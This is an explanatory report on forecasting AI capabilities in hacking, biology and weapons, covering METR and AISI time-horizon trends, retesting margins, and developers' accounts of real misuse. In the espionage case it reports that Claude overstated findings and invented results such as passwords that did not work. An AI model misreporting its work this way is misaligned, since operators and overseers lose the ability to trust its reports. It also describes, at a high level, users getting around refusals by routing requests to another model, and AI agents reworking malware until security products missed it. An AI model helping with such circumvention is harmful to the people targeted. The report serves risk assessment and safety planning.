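METR has the fewest tasks at the lengths that matter most for a forecast. In January 2026, it more than doubled the number of tasks that take people eight hours or longer, but these were still only 31 of 228, and none took more than 30 hours. When Claude Opus 4.6 came out the next month, METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a horizon would take about 13 months to grow from the bottom of that interval to the top. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on those tasks.

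With so few long tasks, small choices have large effects on the estimate. When METR left out the tasks it had published, Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 40%, to 7 hours and 11 minutes, mostly because the model had done very well on a handful of machine-learning problems among them. Better results can also lower the estimate. When METR counted all of the model's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes as successes, the estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Those failures had made the fitted curve slope gently, and without them it could drop more steeply at the long end.

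METR's figures for how long people take are also rough. METR estimates that about 80% of its timings are within a factor of three of a task's true length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, carried this uncertainty through to the final results. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If every horizon is too high by the same factor, the trend line shifts without changing its slope.

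An error of that kind is tolerable in a forecast. At the current rate, a factor of 2.3 is a little over four months of progress, whichever year the forecast is for. An error in the doubling time is worse because it grows the further ahead the forecast looks. Forecasts based on doubling times of 3.6 and seven months differ threefold after one year and more than ninefold after two. METR may have timed stronger people on the harder tasks, which would affect the slope, but ErnestScribbler could not test for this bias.

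Even a perfectly measured trend may not continue. METR found that steady doubling fitted the record up to March 2025 much better than a straight line. But the early part of an S-shaped curve looks the same as steady doubling, so the record gives little idea of when growth will slow. Growth could also speed up if models help to build their successors. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) drew on METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. They now expect AI to be able to replace human AI researchers sometime in 2027. METR's estimate doesn't justify halving the 3.6-month doubling time, though, because the models METR measured probably already reflect some of the extra speed.

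A horizon of several weeks may not mean very much. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who works at METR, points out that people usually divide a month-long software project into smaller jobs. A model that can do each job might then complete a project of any length, if another copy of the model can plan and assign the work. Cotra doubts this will work completely, because dividing a six-month project so cleanly might itself be a two-month task.

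The evidence for the trend also comes mostly from software. Epoch AI found a recent acceleration in AI progress on measures that focus on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and developers can therefore train models by trial and error. It warned that other abilities may not have sped up as much. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a similar contrast in METR's November results. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. Much of hacking resembles programming because a program can confirm a break-in. Laboratory projects give slower and less certain feedback, so a doubling time for software is a poor guide to how fast models will improve at them.

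### The token budget behind a trend

AISI tracks hacking separately, using the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a similar figure from Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm that applied METR's method with ten professional security experts. Lyptus found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024.

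Both groups gave models only 2 to 2.5 million tokens for each task. In July 2026, AISI's *More compute, more capability* reported results with 50 million. The horizon of the best models rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours, and one recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. The larger budget also made the trend in horizons among models from the past year about 60% steeper.

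The trend steepens because longer tasks need more tokens. AISI's rule of thumb is that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that would take a person a minute, millions on one that would take an hour, and billions on one that would take a week. So a low token limit cuts off the longest tasks, which only the newer models could have finished. AISI has checked this relationship only for hacking and software tasks, and individual tasks vary widely around it.

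A forecaster who ignores the budget can be very wrong. According to The Decoder, the horizon doubles every 40 to 50 days on AISI's steeper trend, compared with every 67 to 91 days at the smaller budget. Over a year, the slower range would multiply the horizon by between 16 and 44, and the faster range by between about 160 and 560. A 500-fold increase is not a sound basis for planning, and AISI describes its fitted trend as "not a future prediction, nor a fixed law". But two careful teams using different budgets could test the same models on the same tasks and publish forecasts that differ tenfold.

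A forecast should sensibly assume a budget that the attacker in the threat model could afford. For hacking, this suggests using the larger budget. AISI found that a run with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60, which even a petty criminal could pay. The small-budget trend mainly shows what people can do with little effort.

### Predicting from general ability

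A forecaster can also use a general measure of ability that combines many tests, rather than extending the results of one test. Suppose three earlier models with general scores of 130, 140 and 150 solved 10%, 30% and 60% of a set of hacking puzzles. An S-shaped curve through those points suggests that a model with a score of 155 would solve roughly three-quarters of them. The forecaster still has to guess the next model's general score, but general scores tend to change more steadily than results on one small set of puzzles.

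The method assumes that specific abilities will keep improving in line with general ability. A model trained heavily on hacking may solve far more puzzles than the method predicts from its general score. The method also gives little warning of improvement when every earlier model scored zero, because many different curves fit those scores.

Predictions of this kind can be much too high for ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared METR time horizons predicted from models' scores on Epoch AI's general index with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% reliability, the predicted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's own figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The prediction for the best models in September 2026 was 26.7 hours, while OpenAI's central estimate works out at about 12 minutes.

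Naam answers several objections, including that Epoch's index may be the wrong measure and that some of the models' tasks may have been impossible. The last objection could matter a lot, since a few impossible tasks at every length would make 80% reliability very hard to reach. For a frontier red team, it also matters which kind of work an attack resembles. Breaking into a simulated network has a clear goal, as METR's tasks do. Running a secret weapons project is probably more like the messy work inside a company, so a forecast from benchmark scores is more likely to exaggerate what a model could contribute there.

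### Asking forecasters

People can consider factors that a fitted curve leaves out, such as how hard it is to obtain laboratory equipment. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records to estimate the 2028 risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The participants then revised their estimates under various assumptions about what AI models could do and which safeguards were in place.

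In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median specialist put the baseline risk at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if models gained several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments. The forecast estimates consequences, which time horizons and benchmarks cannot measure. It also gives developers a warning sign, because they can test models for those abilities.

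But events will rarely show whether the specialists were right. If the true risk is 1.5% a year, the chance of ten years without such an epidemic is 0.985^10, or about 86%. If the risk is 0.3%, the chance is about 97%. Ten years without one would be likely in both cases, and so would be only weak evidence that the risk is the lower figure. And an epidemic in 2028 would not by itself show whether a model had contributed to it.

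Forecasts are easier to check when they predict the results of an experiment. Before Active Site published the results of its trial with laboratory novices, the Forecasting Research Institute collected predictions from generalists and from specialists in biosecurity and virology. The generalists' predictions were more accurate. After seeing the results and one another's forecasts, the forecasters agreed much more closely about the risk of an epidemic. That agreement is useful if they learned something from the trial, but reading each other's answers can also lead people to the same mistake.

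### Today's best result as a preview

Better elicitation can get a current model to do some of what a later model will do with an ordinary prompt. In its guidance on elicitation, UK AISI suggested using this as a way to forecast that takes few resources, though it described the idea only as promising. A tester would use the best score a skilled team can get from the current model as an estimate of what the public will get from a successor.

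AISI's July results allow a rough estimate of how far ahead such a preview might reach. Raising the budget from 2.5 to 50 million tokens lengthened the best horizon from 2 hours to 14, a factor of seven, or about 2.8 doublings. At the doubling time of 4.7 months AISI had measured with the small budget, models would need about 13 months to make the same gain without the extra tokens. At the faster rate The Decoder gives for the past year's models, they would need six to eight months. So a test with a generous budget may preview what a small-budget run will achieve six months to a year later.

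Previewing a new model by giving an older one more tokens assumes that both changes improve performance in the same way, which is only partly true. AISI cites an Epoch AI test in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch. A recent model used up to a billion tokens to make progress that earlier models could not. A preview also stops working once the highest score testers can get from the older model is close to 100%, because the next model cannot score noticeably higher. AISI also found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test, so a preview may be right on average but wrong about the particular skill a tester is worried about.

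Still, unlike the other methods, this one is useful even if its preview turns out to be a bad forecast, because the preview describes what a well-equipped attacker could do with the current model.

### How earlier forecasts fared

A forecast is too late if the ability arrives before the forecast date, and too early if it arrives after that date or never. Forecasts that are too late are the dangerous kind for safety planning. The table covers predictions with at least a rough date or number, and some trends that people could have used as predictions.

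| Subject | Forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software tasks | About 7 hours by November 2026, from the 2025 trend | Up to 27 hours | Late |
| Software tasks | 24 hours by the end of 2026 (made in January) | Up to 27 hours in November | Close |
| Software tasks | Over 100 hours by the end of 2026 (made in March) | Up to 27 hours in November | Probably early |
| Hacking horizon | Doubling every 8 months, then every 4.7 | Two models well above the trend by May 2026 | Late |
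| Turning flaws into attacks | Steady progress since early 2025 | One model about 7 months ahead | Late |
| Novices in a laboratory | 27% finish the core tasks with a model | 5.2% finished | Too high |
| Biological risk | Serious within two to three years of July 2023 | No agreed measure | Cannot be scored |
| Deadly epidemic | 0.3% to 1.5% risk in 2028 | Still to come | Cannot be scored yet |

The first row applies the formula to METR's older figures. In March 2025, the longest horizon was about an hour. If it had doubled every seven months, it would have reached 2^(20/7), or about 7 hours, by November 2026, and 27 hours only in December 2027. METR measured the 27 hours on new tasks, so that figure is not strictly comparable with the older ones. But even if it were too high by a factor of 2.3, the true horizon would be about 12 hours, and the trend would still have predicted that growth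 too late.

In January 2026, Cotra forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a middle 60% range of 15 to 40. This allowed for faster progress than the old trend, which implied a little under 20 hours. Opus 4.6 then came out with an estimated horizon more than twice that of the model released two and a half months earlier. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called the January forecast much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by December.

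Cotra's January forecast now looks better than the correction. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, the best public models will reach about 35 hours by the end of the year, which is within the original range. This isn't quite settled, because Cotra warned in March that the estimate for Opus 4.6 was very noisy and that METR might not be able to measure such long horizons. But it shows how one striking result, from a test with few tasks left that are hard enough for the models, can make a good forecast worse.

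In hacking, the largest miss was Claude Mythos Preview, which arrived in April 2026, although the trend since early 2025 implied a model like it would arrive around November. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) measured that trend by combining about fifteen benchmarks, most of them measuring how well a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. It adjusted some scores for faults in the tests. On one benchmark, for example, the designers thought only 60% to 70% of the flaws could lead to a full attack, so Epoch AI treated 65% as a perfect score. On the combined index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval from 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

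Sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos Preview on several tests. Epoch AI found that the disagreement arose partly because some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5 in ability. Many of the tests were also nearly saturated, and the gap between the models became clear only on newer, harder ones. Progress was speeding up at the time, but a forecaster relying on the old tests would have thought it was slowing down.

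Epoch AI did not find the same clear jump in discovering flaws. Among 21 large organisations, newly recorded serious flaws were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for using its models to look for flaws, so increased searching may explain much of the rise. In curl, a widely used program that developers had already searched with other AI tools, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Determining whether this ability was ahead of its trend would require a test that holds spending constant.

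AISI also expected Zero Energy to be beaten later than it was, but it had published no date, so the size of its error can't be measured.

Anthropic's warning about biology is the hardest to judge. In July 2023 the company gave a period of two to three years, which ended between July 2025 and July 2026, and added the condition "if unmitigated". Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards in May 2025, which suggests that its own timetable held up, while the novices' results in Active Site's trial suggest that the danger was less advanced. Neither tests the warning, because Anthropic and other developers did add safeguards, so the condition did not hold for their models, and because the company had never said what would count as the risk becoming real. Even if there were no attacks, that would not show that the warning was wrong. Anthropic would have had to name a task, a kind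 of person and a success rate to make it checkable.

A forecast's score can also depend on who scores it. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by the AI Futures Project, described very rapid progress driven by AI doing AI research. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues, some of whom wrote the scenario, calculated that AI's speedup of research at Anthropic was about five months ahead of the scenario's schedule. Eleven days later, Naam found that the scenario had implied task horizons, the length of tasks AI can complete, 111 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure. Both can be right, because Lifland and colleagues compared the pace of progress at Anthropic, while Naam compared task horizons at OpenAI.

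On this record, models have mostly improved faster than forecast at tasks that a computer can check, while the one well-tested forecast about hands-on laboratory work overestimated how much models would help. The sample is small, and several of the forecasts are about the same few models. The laboratory forecast was also of a different kind, since it concerned the help that existing models would give and not when a new ability would arrive. Still, the record is a reason not to apply the same correction to every field. A developer that has been surprised by its models' hacking should make its next hacking forecast earlier, without assuming that it has been equally wrong about biology.

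### From a forecast to a retesting date

Developers use forecasts to decide when to test again and how large a safety margin to keep until then. If a horizon doubles every d months and the next test is n months away, the margin has to allow for growth by a factor of 2^(n/d). With a doubling time of 3.6 months, this factor is about 1.8 for a three-month interval and 3.2 for a six-month one. Doubling the interval, as Anthropic did in 2024, squares the factor.

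The same formula gives a deadline. Suppose a developer wants stronger protections in place before its models reach a horizon of 100 hours, and its best model is now at 27. The time remaining is

t = d × log₂(100/27),

which is about 6.8 months if horizons double every 3.6 months and 13.2 months if they double every seven. If the protections take four months to build, the developer could wait until the next test at the slower rate but would have less than three months to spare at the faster one. And if the measured horizon is too low by a factor of 2.3, the models are really at 62 hours and will reach 100 in about two and a half months. The developer would already be too late.

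These calculations assume smooth growth, but models arrive one at a time. The estimated horizon rose from about 5 hours to about 12 between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months apart. A developer that tested every six months could have missed that step, so it is safer to also test every major new model. Measuring a horizon also takes METR at least one to two weeks, and sometimes longer if its software fails or it has to check many runs for cheating.

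The margin should also allow for surprises. Suppose a developer tests its models' hacking ability every six months and wants to be ready for another model seven months ahead of trend. It must then plan for 13 months of ordinary progress. At AISI's small-budget doubling time of 4.7 months, that raises the margin from a factor of 2.4 to 6.8. Few developers would want to treat a model as dangerous when it is still nearly seven times below a threshold. They could instead choose a smaller margin and test more often, or build the protections early and leave them switched off until a test shows they are needed.

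Google's framework already allows for more frequent tests. Larger token budgets would also help. AISI is trying to find the smallest budget beyond which a model solves no new tasks, and whether runs with small budgets can predict the results of runs with large ones. If they can, testers could check models more often without running a full test each time.

Retesting cannot replace a margin for an open-weight model, because nobody can recall the model once its weights are published. In a project for the risk-assessment group SaferAI, Eli and Joel argued that anyone assessing the release or theft of a model's weights should allow for the tools and further training that people add later. They tried to estimate how fast these additions improve a model, but concluded that there was too little data and that researchers would need to run experiments directly on dangerous abilities. Until then, a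 developer that publishes a model's weights has to choose a margin that covers an unlimited period, without a reliable growth rate to put into the formula.

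## What misuse in the world adds to the tests

Tests and forecasts don't show what people do with AI models after release. Some of the evidence on this comes from threat-intelligence reports, in which a developer describes people it has caught misusing its products. These cases involve real targets and real motives, which no test can fully reproduce. But the reports have no comparison group, and the developer that collects the evidence also decides what to publish.

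### How cases come to light

Developers find most cases by watching their own services. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for hacking-related violations between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated systems or its investigators had found these accounts. Sometimes a filter blocks one request and staff then examine everything else the user has done. Developers also pass tips to each other. A tip from OpenAI led Anthropic to someone in Kenya who was producing fake grassroots political posts in batches of 50, though the posts never reached a real audience.

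This monitoring misses anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines. It can also miss people whose requests look ordinary and customers whose conversations the developer has agreed not to store. The developer then chooses which of the cases it has found to report. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, says the company chose the most notable and novel cases, which "aren't typical misuse".

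The number of published cases is a poor guide to how common misuse is. If a developer catches 5% of 1,000 offenders one year and 10% of 1,000 the next, its count doubles even though misuse has not changed.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a hacking campaign that it attributed to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful of them. Anthropic estimated in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) that Claude had done 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from exploring a network to breaking in.

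If people did only 10% to 20% of the work, the same staff could in principle run five to ten times as many operations. The real gain was probably smaller, because the operators had to check Claude's claims. Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes invented results, such as passwords that did not work. Some of its work may also have been searching that a human team would have skipped.

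The campaign suggests that a model can do most of the work in an attack it could not complete alone, so tests in which a model works alone may understate the danger. No model finished The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, until April 2026, but seven months earlier people were using an older model to break into real organisations. They made decisions at a few important points and supplied ordinary security tools and software to coordinate the agents. The real targets may have been easier than the simulated one, since an attacker with 30 targets needs only a few to be weak.

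Outsiders can check very little of this account. Anthropic named no victims and published none of the technical traces, such as network addresses, that other organisations could look for in their own records. It did not explain how it calculated the model's share of the work or how it identified the group's sponsor. It treated the speed of the requests, several per second at the peak, as proof that the model was working autonomously. That speed does show that software was sending the requests, but not how good the model's decisions were. Anthropic could see only the group's use of Claude, so it may have missed work done with other tools.

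Anthropic had some reason for discretion, because publicity can harm victims, and it did inform the authorities and affected organisations. The 2026 report gives outsiders more to examine, including technical traces for several cases and, as WDBO notes, snippets of malicious code and prompts. One case concerns Russian espionage by a group that Anthropic linked to Midnight Blizzard, which the US government has tied to Russia's foreign intelligence service, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). Microsoft had separately described one of the group's methods that July. This supports the claim that the operation took place, but the evidence for how much Claude contributed still comes from Anthropic's records.

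### What attackers added to the models

The Russian group targeted more than 20 organisations and took email from at least eight. Its AI agents tested its malware against security products and reworked it until the products no longer detected it. But Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra was hardly better than its predecessor at avoiding detection. An attacker who can test a tool against security products and try again may do much better than we would expect from a low stealth score, just as repeated attempts raised scores in the elicitation experiments. Still, getting past automatic detection is easier than going unnoticed by an alert security team.

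Another group, of Chinese-speaking operators, targeted about 50 organisations and continuously searched for unknown software flaws. It found several in a major security product and confirmed them in its own laboratory. Two of the operators were undergraduates, but one of them had interned at a security company, so they were hardly novices. The group used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models, not the Mythos models whose test results had caused so much alarm.

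Anthropic tries to judge uplift in these cases by how far AI increased an attack's speed, scale and depth. It concludes that small groups and individuals ran campaigns that would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. That is an informed judgement, but nobody knows what the same attackers would have done without a model. Some belonged to networks already known for large data thefts, and unusually ambitious attackers may be the quickest to adopt AI.

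A Russian-speaking criminal who had stolen data from hotel-booking companies tried more than a dozen ways to get access to an unreleased Claude model, and none worked.

### Surveillance and conventional weapons

Several of the 2026 cases fall outside the dangers that developers usually test for. A single consultant used Claude to build a surveillance system for Mali's state intelligence service, covering about 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks. Claude did most of the software engineering. The finished system runs on local models, so when Anthropic banned the consultant, it stopped further development with Claude but could not switch the system off.

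In China, an intelligence office concerned with religious affairs replaced teams of analysts with one office that used an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month. Two Iranian units used Claude to build tools for identifying and profiling people. Claude refused their explicit requests for profiling but helped with much of the software.

Anthropic also described six weapons cases, three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. The Yemeni group used Claude in place of software engineers to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. The safeguards blocked many of its requests but not all. The group test-fired a guided rocket. The test apparently failed, and within hours the group returned to Claude to find out why. In one of the Russian cases, a team, probably of freelancers, wrote software for a swarm of attack drones, tested it in simulation and loaded part of it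 onto real circuit boards.

Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026), published alongside these cases, describes a set of tests. In one, models without any tools had to work out where 6,000 photographs were taken. In another, they used a week of posts to estimate where 1,697 social-media users lived. In a third, they wrote software to steer a simulated drone into a vehicle. They had five trials of 12 launches in each of nine settings, and could revise the software between launches.

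| Model | Photographs, median error | Users' homes, median error | Drone hits, easiest setting | Drone hits, all settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 181 km | 21.7 km | 80% | 20% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 km | 20.1 km | 70% | 13% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 47 km | 20.9 km | 53% | 10% |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 385 km | 26.4 km | 15% | 1.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 384 km | 31.3 km | 5% | 0.7% |

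The best players of GeoGuessr, an online game about recognising places, have a median error of 151 km. They see different pictures and can move around the scene, so the comparison is rough.

The median error is also a poor measure of the danger to any one person, since finding an individual takes an estimate much closer than 20 km. At least one model reliably placed 135 of the users within a kilometre of home. Anthropic considered 23 of those results mostly lucky, which leaves 112 people, or about 7%. Most of them had mentioned something specific, such as a street or a university hall.

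The drone scores probably understate how good the finished software was, because they include launches made while the model was still developing it. A model that missed six times, fixed the fault and then hit six times would score 50%. No model could reliably hit a camouflaged or evasive vehicle. With five trials per setting, the gap between 80% and 70% may be due to chance.

The tests and the misuse cases only partly overlap. For surveillance, the tests measured how well a model analyses information about people, whereas the consultant in Mali needed it to write software. For weapons, the models in the tests worked alone without the internet, while the real users had hardware, expertise and colleagues. Anthropic therefore calls its results "a floor rather than a ceiling". The Yemeni rocket's failure suggests that the tests could also overstate what a model can do in practice, since software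 that works in a simulation may still fail in flight. But nobody outside the group knows whether the software, the hardware or something else caused the failure. Anthropic acknowledges that its drone tests used only simulations and that none of the new tests measured uplift directly.

Anthropic chose to test drone software partly because its investigators had found people using Claude for it. Testers can learn from such cases which threat models they have overlooked, even when the cases are poor evidence of how often a threat occurs. None of the four capability thresholds in Anthropic's policy covers conventional weapons. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) argues that AI companies should give conventional threats about as much weight as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones.

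Evidence from outside the companies strengthens that argument. *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) reports interviews in which former members of the Nigerian armed group Boko Haram said they had begun using AI years ago. This evidence didn't depend on a developer catching anyone. In one account, retold by dexteringram in *The handler was the app*, a commander whose fighters kept dying in the trenches around military bases asked a chatbot how motorcycles could jump them. The riders practised, and they took a base.

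A stunt rider might ask a similar question, so a filter would have little reason to block it, and a test of weapons knowledge would not include it. The story depends on former fighters' memories, and it doesn't show how much the chatbot helped and how much the riders' practice did. Still, it shows how a modest answer can matter to people who already have weapons, fighters and a plan.

Juelich also cites a test that the US Government Accountability Office reported in November 2026. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all gave its investigators viable plans for terrorist attacks. This is evidence of weak safeguards but, like the planning trials, it does not show that the plans would work.

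### The missing biological cases

Anthropic's 2026 report also describes five cases of biological research that could be used for good or harm. The users were working scientists who had got around Anthropic's ban on use in their countries, and some had tried to hide the purpose of their research. None of the cases is a known attempt to build a weapon, and Anthropic does not assert that any of the users intended harm.

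These scientists mostly wanted Claude's help with planning studies, analysing data and writing grant applications. In one case, Opus 5 drafted a complete application in about an hour. In another, the safeguards on stronger models limited a researcher to two of Anthropic's weakest models, and Anthropic judged their help to be mainly clerical. These users already had laboratories and training, so trials with novices provide little evidence about them.

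One group of virologists used a platform that sent requests to another company's model if Claude would refuse them. A developer that tests only its own model, with its safeguards on, would underestimate what the platform's users could get. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the operator returned within days.

Anthropic argues that openly malicious requests often come from unsophisticated users, because capable ones would disguise their work as ordinary science. This is plausible, but it makes the cases hard to interpret, because well-disguised weapons research would look like innocent research. When Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

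No known biological attack has used AI, but this is weak evidence that models give attackers no help, because few people attempt such attacks. *Will generative AI fundamentally change terrorist threats*, an article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, argues that terrorists have historically preferred cheap, reliable and adaptable technology, and that many feared uses of AI remain hypothetical. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* similarly expects the effect of AI on terrorism to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary".

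Secrecy makes the record even less informative. Suppose three groups a year try to make a biological weapon with a model's help, and each has a 10% chance of becoming publicly known. The chance that none becomes known is 0.9^3, or about 73%. If better models doubled the number of groups to six, the chance would still be 0.9^6, or about 53%. A year without a known case is more likely than not in both cases, so it would be only weak evidence about whether the number had doubled.

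If filters stop attempts that would otherwise succeed, the absence of attacks is partly evidence that the filters work, and weaker evidence of what the models could do without them.

### Predictions that events could test

Researchers can learn more from future events if they state in advance what they expect. In *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center, Casper, Kamachee, Weinstock and colleagues (2026) make nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major biological, chemical or cyber attack by terrorists using AI may occur. A pre-mortem imagines that something has already gone wrong and asks how it happened.

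Casper explained part of the group's reasoning to Pazzanese (2026) in *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*. The group counts a terrorist attack as major if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. Casper expects the danger to come mainly from biology, chemistry or hacking, and expects the model involved to be either open-weight or closed (its developer keeps the weights private) but poorly safeguarded.

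A mass-casualty bombing planned with a chatbot would count against the expectation about the kind of attack. Given Boko Haram's experience, such a bombing is a real possibility. Most of the hacking in Anthropic's reports is not evidence for or against that expectation, however much damage it did, because it was theft for profit or state espionage rather than terrorism.

The expectation about which model attackers would use would be wrong if they relied on a closed model with strong safeguards. But after an attack, people will be tempted to call any model that helped "poorly safeguarded". To prevent this, independent testers would have to rate the main models' safeguards beforehand and publish the ratings.

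Investigators would also have to find out which model the attackers used. A closed model's developer may have records of the conversations, while an open-weight model may leave traces only on the attackers' computers. If those computers are destroyed or never found, investigators could wrongly conclude that AI played no part in an attack that fits Casper's expectation.
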